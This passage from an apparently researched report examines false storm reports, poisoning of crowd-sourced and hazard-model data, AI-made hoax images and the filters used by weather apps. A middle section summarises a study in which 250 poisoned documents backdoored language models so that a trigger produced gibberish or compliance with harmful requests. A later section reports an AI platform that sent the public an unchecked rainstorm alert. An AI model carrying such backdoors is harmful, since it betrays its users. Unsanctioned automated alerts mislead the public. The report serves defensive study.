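Fang and colleagues also tried two defences. One sorts the answers to each item by size, splits them into four or five groups, takes a weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the workers whose answers most affect the results. Both reduced the damage. Removal worked better, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave the system the number of fake workers. The median defence weakened as the number of fake workers grew. With 30% fake workers, it still left a squared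 error of 14.57 on the temperature forecasts, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found the same weakness with real phone users. Thirty people answered as many as they liked of 19 multiple-choice trivia questions, and the researchers then added simulated liars. Liars who always voted for the second most popular answer had to make up about 21% of the users to change a fifth of the results. When they chose which questions to lie on, less than 12% was enough. In a group this small, that means four or five liars instead of eight. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, and being selective usually reduced the number of liars needed by only one or two.

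In both experiments, the attacker knew a lot, including the method of combining answers and, in the main tests, every honest answer. When Fang and colleagues hid some of the honest answers, the attack did less damage, but usually still more than the simpler attacks did.

False reports are also harder to spot when honest reports are noisy. In *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied apps that add random errors to each reading to protect users' privacy. They mention invented reports of severe storms as one possible attack. Under strong privacy protection, the 2021 median defence cut their attack's damage score by only 26, while their own defence cut it by 182. They attribute both figures to synthetic data, but elsewhere they give the undefended attack a score of only 109 on that data, so the cut of 182 must come from the emotion ratings.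 mPING doesn't add such errors, but people who judge hail by eye already disagree a good deal, which probably makes false reports harder to spot there too.

Other recent attacks target what a system learns about its users. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025), an attack with 20% fake users raised the scores of chosen travel patterns more than fourfold, and simple defences failed. *Poisoning Behavioral-based Worker Selection in Mobile Crowdsensing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) proposes an insider attack on the models that predict how each worker will behave, so that honest workers lose income. A similar attack on weather reporting would make a good storm spotter look unreliable.

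These results apply best to a network whose members have accounts and send reports regularly. In an anonymous app nobody can build up a reputation, so a liar has none to exploit, but the system also cannot give more weight to reports from good observers.

### One person posing as a crowd

Shares such as 10% or 20% are less reassuring when one person can pose as a crowd by running many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. Two research groups have tried this on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from the movements of its users' phones.

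*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes how "bot drivers" with good reputations in Waze faked traffic jams and changed the routes the app recommended. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) then measured how many false cars this took in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. They ran their tests on remote roads in the middle of the night and stopped if a real user came near.

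In tests on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia, one slow imaginary car was always enough to create a traffic jam on the map if the road was empty. When other cars were present, the slow imaginary cars had to outnumber them. In a 50-minute test, three slow imaginary cars kept a jam on the map while two others, representing honest drivers, passed at normal speed.

Waze gives extra weight to the majority. With three cars at 10 miles per hour and two at 30, the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred gives a speed of about 13, while the plain average is 18. This weighting is a sensible way to discount one driver who has stopped, but it helps an attacker who can fake a majority. The researchers ran 1,000 fake cars from a single server and used little of its capacity.

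Waze may well have changed since then, but the arithmetic still applies to weather reports. In a thinly populated county at night, as on an empty road, one report may be the only evidence. A false hail report can also stay in a database for years, whereas a false traffic jam on Waze disappeared within half an hour if no more cars came by.

Earthquake apps face a similar problem. MyShake uses the motion sensors in people's phones to detect shaking. One of the project's open questions, according to *Earthquake Early Warning and Beyond* (2019), is how well it would withstand fake signals from single phones or coordinated groups.

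### When false reports become labels

The experiments on crowds examined only the crowd's combined answer. A spam filter is more like a hazard model because it learns from labels its users supply. *SpamDam* (2024) simulated an attack on a text-message filter in which people reported messages containing a chosen word as spam. The filter trained on these reports then flagged harmless messages containing that word, while its overall performance barely changed.

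The second result matters for weather because a hail model could become much worse for one type of storm without any visible change in its national score. Researchers would have to score it separately by region and type of storm to notice the decline. The first result applies less well to hail, because someone who reports hail supplies only the label, while someone who reports a text message also supplies the message itself.

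Clean labels would not be enough to protect a flood model that also took social media posts as inputs, because an attacker could corrupt the model through the posts. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) studied a classifier that used tweets to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. An attacker could not alter the curated databases that supplied the labels, but could post tweets about software flaws that were in the training set. The classifier gradually learned from these tweets to associate certain words with flaws that nobody exploited.

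Frequent retraining can also make a model vulnerable. In *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker might change the way a continually retrained detector classifies a particular story without editing the story itself. Their early results varied with the complexity of the model and the type of attack. A hazard model that learned from each day's reports would be vulnerable in the same way, and forecast offices would have no time to correct the reports before the model learned from them.

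### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Larger datasets are safer if an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of examples. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found strong evidence that a fixed number is enough for one kind of attack on language models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were trained on more text, as is normal, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every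 model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in a later stage of training, when they taught a model to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

A likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no amount of clean text contradicts the lesson that the trigger should produce gibberish. False hail reports are different because honest reports do contradict them. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar storms, ten false reports raised the learned chance of hail from 2% to 3%. The same increase would take 100 false reports if the training set held 10,000 such storms, and 1,000 if it held 100,000.

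For a hazard model, then, the share of false reports among similar storms matters. Adding a million calm afternoons to the training set would not dilute false reports attached to weak evening thunderstorms. If a kind of storm is so rare that ten more years of data would add only a few examples, the number of false reports needed to distort the model's predictions for it would hardly grow, much like the result for language models.

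The US wind record contains roughly 150,000 gusts from 2006 to 2015. That total would grow by 1% if forecast offices accepted about 1,500 false reports, which is some 30 times the number of false sightings that Geboy counted in 2007. Even then, the false reports would equal only about a tenth of the wrong labels that honest people probably produced by overestimating 50-knot gusts. One hoaxer is therefore very unlikely to spoil a national wind model, but three false reports would double the total for a rural county that had only three reports in the same decade.

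### Models that take floods from the news

The language-model result applies to only one of the two ways someone could corrupt Google's flood records, which Gemini extracted from news stories.

Someone could try to corrupt the language model itself, so that it misreads articles containing a trigger. The 250-document result is relevant, but it doesn't show that this would work. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their attack survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a product, and they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one version of it. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, and inventing a flood with a believable place and date is more complicated than producing gibberish. The trigger would also have to appear in the news stories that the model later reads.

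The simpler way is to publish false stories about floods. The language model would work as intended and extract floods that never happened. The 250-document result doesn't apply here, because this attack uses no trigger and true stories can contradict the false ones. If 250 false stories each produced one record, they would make up about 0.01% of the 2.6 million records in the dataset. The team's check suggests that around 18% of the records are already too inaccurate to use, so another 250 scattered around the world would make no noticeable difference. But if all 250 were about one small city, they could easily outnumber its real floods.

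### Attacks on a forecast's inputs

An attacker can also alter the observations that a trained model receives, without changing its training data. Two papers from 2025 test this kind of attack on AI models that forecast global weather.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, changed less than 0.1% of the measurements given to Google's GenCast and made it forecast extreme wind, rain and heat that were not coming. They also hid real dangers, for example by shifting the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, they could detect fewer than 3.1% of the altered inputs.

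Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked another model, FourCastNet. Random noise in its starting conditions makes little difference to its forecasts, but carefully chosen changes pulled its 24-hour temperature forecast closer to the attacker's target than to the actual temperatures. The attack also worked when the researchers changed only the temperatures over South America. *FABLE* (2025) describes a related attack on forecasts for chosen places.

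Imgrund et al. and Arif et al. both assumed that the attacker had a complete copy of the model and could make precise changes to its gridded input data. An attacker could realistically get a copy, because developers publish many of these models. Making such precise changes is much harder. Imgrund et al. compare it to controlling the data from one weather satellite, which no one could do through a storm-reporting app.

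Altered inputs spoil a model's forecasts only until the inputs are clean again, but a model trained on false reports keeps its error until someone retrains it.

### What an attacker of a hazard model would need to know

To corrupt a hazard model through its training data, someone would need to know which records the model is trained on, how researchers turn those records into labels, and where honest reports are too few to outweigh false ones. They would not need a copy of the model, and much of this information is public because scientists publish their methods so that others can check them.

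In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed a fast attack on linear regression that needs only limited knowledge of how the model is trained. Linear regression is a simple method for predicting a number, such as the price of a house or, in principle, the size of a hailstone.

Timing would be a bigger obstacle. Flora and colleagues trained their 2026 models on 75 days, so a false report from any other day would not have affected what the models learned. A hoaxer has to wait for suitable weather, and can't know during the storm whether researchers will later choose that day, whether they will use it for training or testing, or whether the local office will keep the report.

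An attacker would also get poor feedback. The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes an attack on truth discovery by someone who sees only their own data and the published results. The attacker improved the attack over repeated attempts by learning from each new result. Someone attacking a hail model might wait years for the next version, and would then struggle to tell whether a change came from the false reports, new data or a better design.

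An attacker would therefore struggle to cause a specific error in a particular model. Accidental errors happen more easily, and the borderline hail reports of 2007 could have caused some.

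## Have AI-generated pictures made false damage reports harder to catch?

Most of the hoaxers who misled forecasters sent only words. A picture makes a false report more convincing, and an image generator can now produce one of a tornado over a named town in seconds. Officials have gone out to look for damage, and trains have been stopped, because of such pictures. They are harder to expose than recycled photographs because there is no earlier copy to find. Nobody seems to know how many end up in insurance claims or in the data used to train damage models.

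### Recycled photographs

The Bella Vista hoaxer sent a Missouri television station an old news photograph, which showed a tornado in eastern Oklahoma in March 2007, according to the Associated Press. The hoax took place on 12 June, in 2007 or a later year. The messages were probably as convincing as the photograph, since they gave running updates on cars blown off Highway 79 and a funnel cloud two minutes from a national park. Within minutes an Arkansas station was reporting the tornado too.

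A reused picture contributed to a tornado warning in Gainesville, Missouri. Late one Sunday night, someone posted a picture of a funnel cloud there, and an amateur radio operator passed it to the National Weather Service. The Springfield office issued the warning partly because of the picture and partly because radar showed tightening rotation. A broadcast meteorologist soon found that the picture had appeared on The Weather Channel's website in March 2022, but the warning had already gone out.

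The evidence for the Gainesville case is weak. It comes from *Bogus storm report in SW Missouri Sunday night*, an undated discussion on the Stormtrack forum. Robinson, who started the discussion, has the same name and town as the Little Rock coordinator who told his staff that a hoaxer's report would be "spectacular". If he is the same man, he understood how forecasters decide on warnings, but he worked for a different office. Forecasters might have issued the warning on the radar evidence alone.

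Edited photographs are nearly as old a problem. iMediaEthics describes a composite that placed a 2004 Nebraska storm above a road in Lawton, Oklahoma. Star-Telegram's *Photo showing tornado funnel over Weatherford during Thursday storm fake, restaurant says* reports that a Texas restaurant employee added a funnel cloud to a picture of the town as a joke between friends, and a state senator then shared it. The AccuWeather meteorologist Ferrell (2010) called Photoshop's new ability to fill gaps in a picture with realistic clouds "absolutely terrifying".

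### AI-made pictures that reached officials

In Buena Vista County, Iowa, probably in spring 2026, a resident sent the county's emergency management coordinator a picture of a tornado near the town of Alta. The coordinator and the local fire chief went out to look for damage. The weather service had also seen the picture and phoned her office, but there was no tornado. According to Storm Lake Radio's *Buena Vista County Officials Urge Caution After AI Tornado Hoax*, the sheriff found the picture suspicious because trained spotters were already in the area and people would almost certainly have noticed a tornado beside a busy highway at 4:30 p.m. His office traced the picture to a joke among friends.

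By then other people had reposted the picture as their own. This is a problem for anyone who judges a report by how many people confirm it, because the same picture posted under five names looks like reports from five witnesses.

A similar joke fooled the weather service in North Carolina on 28 July, apparently also in 2026. After receiving a tornado warning on his phone, a man used ChatGPT to make a picture of a funnel cloud and sent it to friends on Snapchat with a meme. One of them put a screenshot on Facebook, and the National Weather Service then posted the picture on social media, according to Fohner, in *Viral western NC tornado picture was fake, made by AI*. The picture can't have caused the warning, which came first. One person wrote that the warning and the picture together had made them take shelter, though the warning alone was reason enough to do so.

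On 2 June 2026, during severe weather in Belcourt, North Dakota, a fake picture of a tornado near the town led many people to call emergency managers. Cunningham (2026) reports in *Charges Uncertain After Fake Tornado Picture Stokes Fear in Belcourt* that the picture started a discussion of "weather terrorism", although the local emergency manager believed it was a prank. Two days later, it was still not known whether anyone would face charges. The federal law on false statements applies more clearly to a lie told to the weather service than to a picture shown to neighbours, and a prankster can say that the picture was never meant as a report.

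Fake pictures can also circulate alongside real tornadoes. CTV News reported that researchers at the Northern Tornadoes Project, a Canadian storm-survey team, saw four false tornado pictures during and after a storm around London, Ontario, on 19 May. The same storm produced two tornadoes, one of which travelled 26 kilometres. The project's director feared that Environment Canada might issue a warning based on a false image. A forecaster who has seen several fakes may also dismiss a genuine picture. The project's own tornado count is fairly safe from fakes because its staff survey the damage on the ground.

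The best-confirmed disruption happened on a British railway. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, and a picture of a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half, delaying 32 services, according to 1News (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) says that a safety team inspected the bridge, which was intact, in the early hours.

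A government minister confirmed the case in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces. Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from the public. Its normal response is to stop or slow the trains and send staff to inspect, while asking drivers and checking cameras and sensors on the structure. That seems right, since a short delay at night does far less harm than a train crossing a broken bridge.

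The minister called the picture AI-generated, but five days earlier the law firm CMS had described its origin as unverified in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). The published evidence of AI editing is modest. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which helped identify places where someone might have altered it. Network Rail didn't need to know how the picture was made, because its engineers could inspect the bridge.

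### An AI-written rainstorm alert in China

A Chinese case from July 2026 involved text rather than pictures, and no hoaxer was involved. A public-service platform texted residents an alert about an extreme rainstorm. Its software had collected scattered information from the internet, written the alert and sent it automatically, and nobody at the platform had checked with the local weather service. The alert differed greatly from the official forecast. The authorities learned of it from members of the public, according to *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* (王, 2026), a Beijing News story based on an announcement from China's weather administration.

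Officials summoned the person in charge of the platform and ordered the platform to stop issuing weather information, delete what it had published, and explain how and when it would fix the problem. Under Chinese law, only the state weather service may issue public forecasts and severe-weather warnings, and others who issue them can be fined up to 50,000 yuan. The story doesn't mention a fine.

It is unclear whether the online information was false or the software combined true items badly, but nobody read the message before the public did. In 2007 a forecaster had to believe a false report before it could affect a warning, and could compare it with the radar. On a platform like this one, a few invented posts about flooded streets might trigger an alert. Google also used a language model to produce its flood records, but it used them to train a forecasting model, not to alert the public directly.

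### How damage models learn from photographs

A damage classifier is a model that sorts pictures by the damage they show. It learns from photographs that people have labelled, for instance as "none", "minor" or "severe".

Social media is an attractive source of information because posts can arrive before field reports, especially when roads or official channels are unusable. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of AI-written disaster posts, cites the 2010 Haiti earthquake, when messages from the public helped to map what people needed. Insurers also receive photographs with claims, and *A $1,200 claim took eight months*, by Green (2026), describes systems that use photographs of damaged vehicles to estimate the force of a collision and the likelihood of injury.

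A fake picture can mislead a trained model into recommending payment for a dent that does not exist. This is more likely if no person looks at the claim. *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, from the US insurance industry's National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), cites a projection that 70% of standard claims would need little or no human involvement by 2025. If the insurer pays, the photograph may stay in its archive with a repair cost attached, and a later model may learn from both.

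How a fake picture affects training depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Suppose someone posts a realistic fake of a flooded street and a researcher labels it "flood". That label is acceptable for a model that only has to recognise floods in pictures, because the fake shows what a flood looks like. Some researchers add synthetic pictures on purpose. The survey *AI and Generative AI Transforming Disaster Management* (2025) cites a wildfire detector trained partly on pictures from an image generator. But the flood label is false for a model that learns where and when floods happen, as it would be for an old photograph of a real flood in another town.

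Fakes could still harm the first kind of model if they were much more common among the "severe" pictures than among the others. The model might then learn to treat an image generator's faint traces as a sign of damage, and overrate slight damage in photographs that phones had enhanced with AI. This is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of it in a working damage model.

### How many claim photographs are fake?

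No insurer or industry body appears to have published a measured rate of AI-altered pictures in claims. The available figures are either opinions or increases reported without a baseline.

The most recent large survey comes from Verisk, a company that sells data and fraud-detection tools to insurers. According to Carrier Management (2026), 99% of the insurance professionals surveyed said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation, though some may have seen it only once. Risk & Insurance's *Younger Consumers More Willing to Alter Insurance Claim Photos* (2026) gives the sample as 300 claims professionals and 1,000 US consumers. Among the consumers, 55% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers saw at least some likelihood that they would bend the rules by slightly editing a photograph or document for a claim. These respondents have not necessarily done so, and some may count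 brightening a dark photograph as bending the rules.

An earlier British survey came closer to estimating a rate. Sprout.ai, which sells claims automation, found that 64% of claims handlers suspected AI alteration of documents in 5% to 10% of cases, according to Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024). But the handlers were guessing, and the question covered documents as well as pictures. The NICB article mentions a large British insurer that saw doctored claim photographs rise by 300% in a year, which could mean a rise from 50 to 200 or from 5,000 to 20,000. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. According to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*, Aviva, another British insurer, has also reported more claims supported by AI-generated images, especially for cars, but the article gives no separate count of them.

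To measure the rate of fakes, an insurer would have to send someone to inspect the damage in a random sample of claims, including those nobody suspected. Counting only the fakes its software caught would leave out those convincing enough to escape detection.

### Earlier copies, metadata and watermarks

Reverse image search works well on recycled photographs because it looks for other copies of a picture online. The meteorologist in the Gainesville case needed an earlier copy to find, whatever method he or she used. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy, so a search finds nothing, which is also the normal result for an honest witness's new photograph.

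A phone stores metadata with a photograph, such as the time, the location and the type of device. *The Fraudulent Image Analysis Edition*, a paper from Shift Technology, which sells fraud detection, recommends comparing metadata with the claim but warns that people can alter it almost as easily as the picture. Honest customers also lose it when they send screenshots or crop a photograph to show the damage. The friend who took a screenshot of the North Carolina funnel cloud would have lost any metadata too, without trying to hide anything.

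Signed provenance is harder to forge. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if someone changes the file. But many genuine photographs have no such record, so a forecaster can't reject every picture without one. A signature also doesn't prove the scene is real, because someone can use a signing camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen.

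Some image generators hide a watermark in the pictures they make. In August 2026 a Facebook account posted two pictures of a Nepalese town, supposedly before and after a flash flood. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) ran them through OpenAI's Verify tool, which found a SynthID watermark in both, so even the "before" picture was AI-generated. A watermark is strong evidence that a picture is fake, but its absence proves little, since a hoaxer can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

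### How well do AI-image detectors work?

Detectors look for traces of AI in the picture itself, so in principle they can catch a new fake that has no metadata or watermark. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Many of the images had accompanied claims about public events, but only some of those events were disasters.

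The ten detectors built only to classify images caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs.

Even the better result could cause problems for an insurer. The table applies both sets of rates to 10,000 claim photographs, using two invented shares of fakes because the real share is unknown.

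| Share of fakes | Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 300 of 500 | 149 of 9,500 |
| 5% | Average image classifier | 138 of 500 | 1,102 of 9,500 |
| 1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 of 100 | 155 of 9,900 |
| 1% | Average image classifier | 28 of 100 | 1,148 of 9,900 |

If 1% of the photographs were fake, most of the customers the best detector flagged would be honest. In September 2026, an investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark was already worried that insurers were dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

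Detectors score higher on older benchmarks. One classifier that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 95% on eight other collections but 61% on theirs, where guessing would score 50%. Combining several detectors would be of limited help, because at least three quarters of them misclassified the same 37% of the fakes as real.

The general-purpose models also relied partly on clues outside the pictured scene. Cropping the surrounding text from 126 fakes that had circulated inside posts or collages lowered Gemini's catch rate from 78% to 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 62% to 34%. Information about past events also helped. The model Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. A model would have no such information about a tornado reported five minutes ago, so these scores may overstate how well models would catch fakes during live warnings.

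Detectors are particularly weak at catching small edits, which are often what an insurance fraudster needs. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, from a company that sells detection software, demonstrates the problem with an AI-made crack in a real coffee table. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) argues that detectors depend on traces spread across the whole picture. Its test set has 30,000 real photographs, each with two edited versions, and the typical edit covers only about 4% of the image. Yet 58% of the insurers in Verisk's survey were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs, compared with 32% for deepfakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* suggests that some of this confidence is misplaced, since most of the detectors it tested missed some edits even when they correctly accepted the original.

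An edit can also remove a hazard. One image in the benchmark is a photograph that someone submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard, after editing out two parked vehicles. False storm reports nearly always add events, but a landlord or builder may have reason to hide damage. A model trained on such pictures would underestimate the damage.

Sharing a picture online removes some of the evidence used to detect fakes. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and fake images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram. Facebook shrank images to at most 720 pixels wide, and X to at most 1,200. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would therefore keep about 3% of its pixels on Facebook and 9% on X. Both platforms also compressed the files, which blurs the fine patterns that many detectors depend on. Training detectors on shared images can recover some accuracy,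 but the platforms often change how they process images. An insurer or weather service is considerably better placed to detect a fake if it receives the original file than if it finds the picture on Facebook.

Even a perfect detector could show only whether AI had altered a picture. The recycled photographs from Oklahoma and The Weather Channel would have passed, and a genuine photograph that a phone had sharpened automatically might fail. Text poses the same problem. *CrisisFake* includes human posts that a language model had only proofread and AI-written posts based on verified facts. Flagging either kind as AI would not help an emergency manager determine whether a road was flooded.

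In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise suggests that insurers get better evidence by asking for original files, several photographs from different angles with an object to show scale, or a live video call in which an adjuster tells the customer where to point the camera. The pair of fake pictures from Nepal suggests that extra photographs alone offer limited protection. A live call is much harder to fake because the customer doesn't know in advance what the adjuster will ask to see. A forecaster could also video-call a witness who has a good connection and is in no danger, though there may be no time during a tornado.

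## Which automatic checks catch false reports?

Forecasters rarely have time to check a report by video call during a tornado, but a program can test any report in seconds. It can count the reports from one phone, compare the stated location with the phone's location, check the radar for a storm and search for similar reports nearby. In the Swiss hail app, which has the fullest published figures, the radar check rejects by far the most reports, but it does little to stop someone who waits for a real storm before sending a false report.

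### mPING, the minimal design

mPING's only automatic defences are a format check, a 30-second limit and a ban on moving the map pin. The National Severe Storms Laboratory otherwise trusts the crowd to be consistent, "absent a county-wide (or even nationwide) conspiracy to corrupt the mPING data".

The 30-second limit was probably already in force during the false reports of July 2020. The FAQ page that mentions it is undated, but it lists mPING reports on forecasters' workstations and a worldwide map as future features. NSSL's *mPING Weather App Goes Global*, dated 11 January 2016, announces that both have arrived, so the FAQ text was written at least about four and a half years before the attack.

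The 2016 update also let television stations and private companies build mPING reporting into their own apps. The FAQ describes the limit as a feature of newer versions of the mPING app, so it may not apply to reports sent another way.

Tornado reports are a partial exception to the open design. According to Elmore's slides, they go only to the weather service and do not appear on the public map. A hoaxer therefore can't use the map to show the public a false tornado report, but the report still reaches a forecaster.

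Other mPING reports have since moved closer to the official record and now appear in the software that handles public storm reports, as Michael Lewis of the Northern Indiana forecast office described on a weather service forum. In his example, a web-form report of a fallen grain elevator leg, which showed the sender's internet address, came from nearly the same place and time as an mPING report of broken power poles. Lewis asked for a way to tell the two kinds apart at a glance, which would help because one person could have sent both.

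### What the Swiss filters remove

MeteoSwiss added hail reporting to its weather app in May 2015. Users pick a size by comparing the hailstones with a coffee bean, a coin or, since 2017, a golf ball or tennis ball. In *Experiences with >50,000 Crowdsourced Hail Reports in Switzerland*, Barras, Hering and colleagues (2019) ran 41,281 hail reports through a series of filters and counted how many reports each filter removed.

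| Filter, in the order applied | Reports removed | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the area that Swiss radars cover well | 479 | 1% |
| Duplicate from the same user | 724 | 2% |
| More than 30 minutes between the hail and the report | 3,195 | 8% |
| No strong radar echo nearby | 16,892 | 41% |
| Suspicious pattern from one user | 327 | 1% |
| **Reports left** | **19,664** | **48%** |

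The radar filter removed 46% of the reports that reached it, but nobody knows how many of those were lies. Some users probably mistook winter sleet for hail.

A small comparison suggests that the remaining reports are fairly accurate. The researchers matched 110 of them with 25 entries in the European Severe Weather Database, a separate collection. For 21 of the entries, at least one app user had chosen the same hail size. This test is lenient because each entry had more than four app reports on average, so one could match by luck.

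### Rate limits and account rules

A limit on reports per phone works best against people who send many false reports. mPING's limit is too loose to stop them, since a prankster with one phone could still use 500 reports to draw a figure on the map in just over four hours. A limit of five a day would have been more useful in 2007, when one computer sent more than 25 false reports in a weekend. But it would not have stopped that year's false tornado report from Blue Mound, because a hoaxer needs only one report to claim a tornado.

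The Swiss app stores an anonymous ID with each report, which allows stricter rules. Barras and colleagues rejected reports from anyone who sent at least three different sizes, including the largest, within an hour. They also rejected reports from users who sent more than three in a day and typed in a different location for each.

Kopp, Hering and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of weather-radar-based hail metrics with crowdsourced observations from Switzerland*, added a simpler rule, discarding reports from users who sent more than four in a day. They reasoned that a person sends one report per hailstorm and is very unlikely to experience five hailstorms in a day. A storm chaser might, but Switzerland probably has few storm chasers.

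The German weather service wanted to deter sabotage without collecting personal data, so its WarnWetter app attaches a random device ID to each report (Kempf 2021, *Experience from large-scale crowdsourcing via weather apps*). The ID is not linked to the user's accounts or hardware, so German law does not treat it as personal information. mPING could do the same and still not know who its users are.

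A random ID is only useful while the user keeps it. Reinstalling the app probably produces a new one, so a determined hoaxer could start again. In Germany each new account might cost money, because only the paid version of the app accepts reports. Kempf attributes this restriction to legal reasons, but it probably also discourages casual pranks.

Limits can also exclude the most helpful users. Between July and November 2020, about 125,000 people sent the German service 660,000 reports. Around 41% of these people reported only once, which left little history to judge them by. About 0.5%, or some 600 people, sent more than 100 reports each and supplied at least 9% of the data. A few of them had written scripts to report readings from their own weather stations. A rule against automated reports would catch these users along with any hoaxer who used a script.

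From September 2017 to July 2020, MeteoSwiss made its reporting function harder to find, partly to see whether this would reduce joke reports. Kopp and colleagues say that quality improved but the number of reports fell sharply. MeteoSwiss has since made the function easy to find again, and by October 2023 it had collected more than 250,000 reports.

### Location rules

mPING's ban on changing the location stops someone from simply typing in a town hundreds of miles away, as the woman in Ohio did through Spotter Network, but not from making a phone report a false position, as the senders of July 2020 did.

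The rule also causes errors in some honest reports. Someone who takes shelter first and then reports from home, a few miles away, will put the hail in the wrong place.

The Swiss app lets users change the time and place of a report, but records that they did. Researchers can then treat a typed location with more suspicion without rejecting it. Four different typed locations in a day suggest a prank, though a single one is ordinary. A typed place name or postcode is less precise by several hundred metres, which matters little when reports are compared with radar squares a kilometre wide.

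The time filter removed far more Swiss reports than the rules about suspicious users did, but probably few of the reports it removed were lies. Barras and colleagues chose the 30-minute limit because people who report hours later may misremember the size or the time. The limit would also remove a false report that a roofer submitted several days after a storm, unless the roofer had entered it during the storm or falsified the phone's clock.

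### Comparing a report with other evidence

A plausibility check compares a report with evidence from another source. The Swiss filter checks for a radar echo of at least 35 dBZ within 4 kilometres of the report and within 15 minutes of the stated time. The dBZ scale for echo strength is logarithmic, so a 45 dBZ echo is ten times as strong as a 35 dBZ echo. The filter allows some distance because wind can carry hailstones 2 to 4 kilometres sideways as they fall.

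This check catches reports of hail under a clear sky but not exaggerated sizes. The tennis-ball category exists mainly to attract suspicious reports, since hailstones that large are extremely rare in Switzerland. After filtering, the dataset still contained more reports of tennis-ball-sized hail than of golf-ball-sized hail, which is very unlikely to be real.

The earlier version of the app, whose largest category was anything over 32 millimetres, had a similar problem. Barras and colleagues compared the filtered reports with MeteoSwiss's radar estimate of the probability of hail. The radar showed some chance of hail near 62% of the reports of 23-millimetre stones, but near only 17% of those in the largest category. They concluded that, after filtering, jokes substantially influenced their statistics only in that category. This is a problem for a model of damaging hail, which depends most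 on reports of the largest stones.

The German app checks hail and tornado reports against radar, lightning reports against radar or lightning detectors, and reports of slippery ground against the temperature in a forecast model. It has no check for fog reports. The app hides suspicious reports from other users but keeps them in the database.

According to Kempf, many of the false reports were drastically wrong, such as severe tornadoes in calm weather, and the checks flagged them reasonably well. Other users disputed only 0.4% of reports, which Kempf takes as a sign that the checks were strict enough. This is weak evidence, because a user in another town can't tell whether a modest report of hail is false. Two years later, *DWD-Crowdsourcing* (Spitzer, Kempf and colleagues, 2023) still described the system as having no sophisticated quality control and said further methods were being developed.

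Earthquake reports are easier to check because seismometers measure where the earthquake was and how strong it was. The US Geological Survey collects descriptions of shaking through its "Did You Feel It?" website and converts them into an intensity, a number for how strongly the ground shook at a place. An equation predicts the intensity from the earthquake's magnitude and distance. According to a review of the system's first 20 years, *USGS “Did You Feel It?”*, the software leaves out any area whose reported intensity differs from the prediction by more than 3 units.

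That margin is wide enough that the software would accept a report of intensity VII, which damages poorly built houses, where the equation predicts IV, which rattles dishes. The agency can't narrow the margin much without rejecting accurate reports, since soft ground can shake much harder than nearby rock.

Private weather stations need a similar test because their owners may put a thermometer in the sun or an anemometer behind a hedge. *Vernier* (2026) describes a weather model trained on readings from 59,535 US land stations, most of them in volunteer and regional networks. Its filter compares each reading with a US forecast model's estimate of current conditions and checks whether the difference is large relative to the usual spread of such differences. A reading 10 degrees too warm stands out, even if that temperature would be normal in another season. The filter removed little data except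 for wind.

### How a filter changed a trained model

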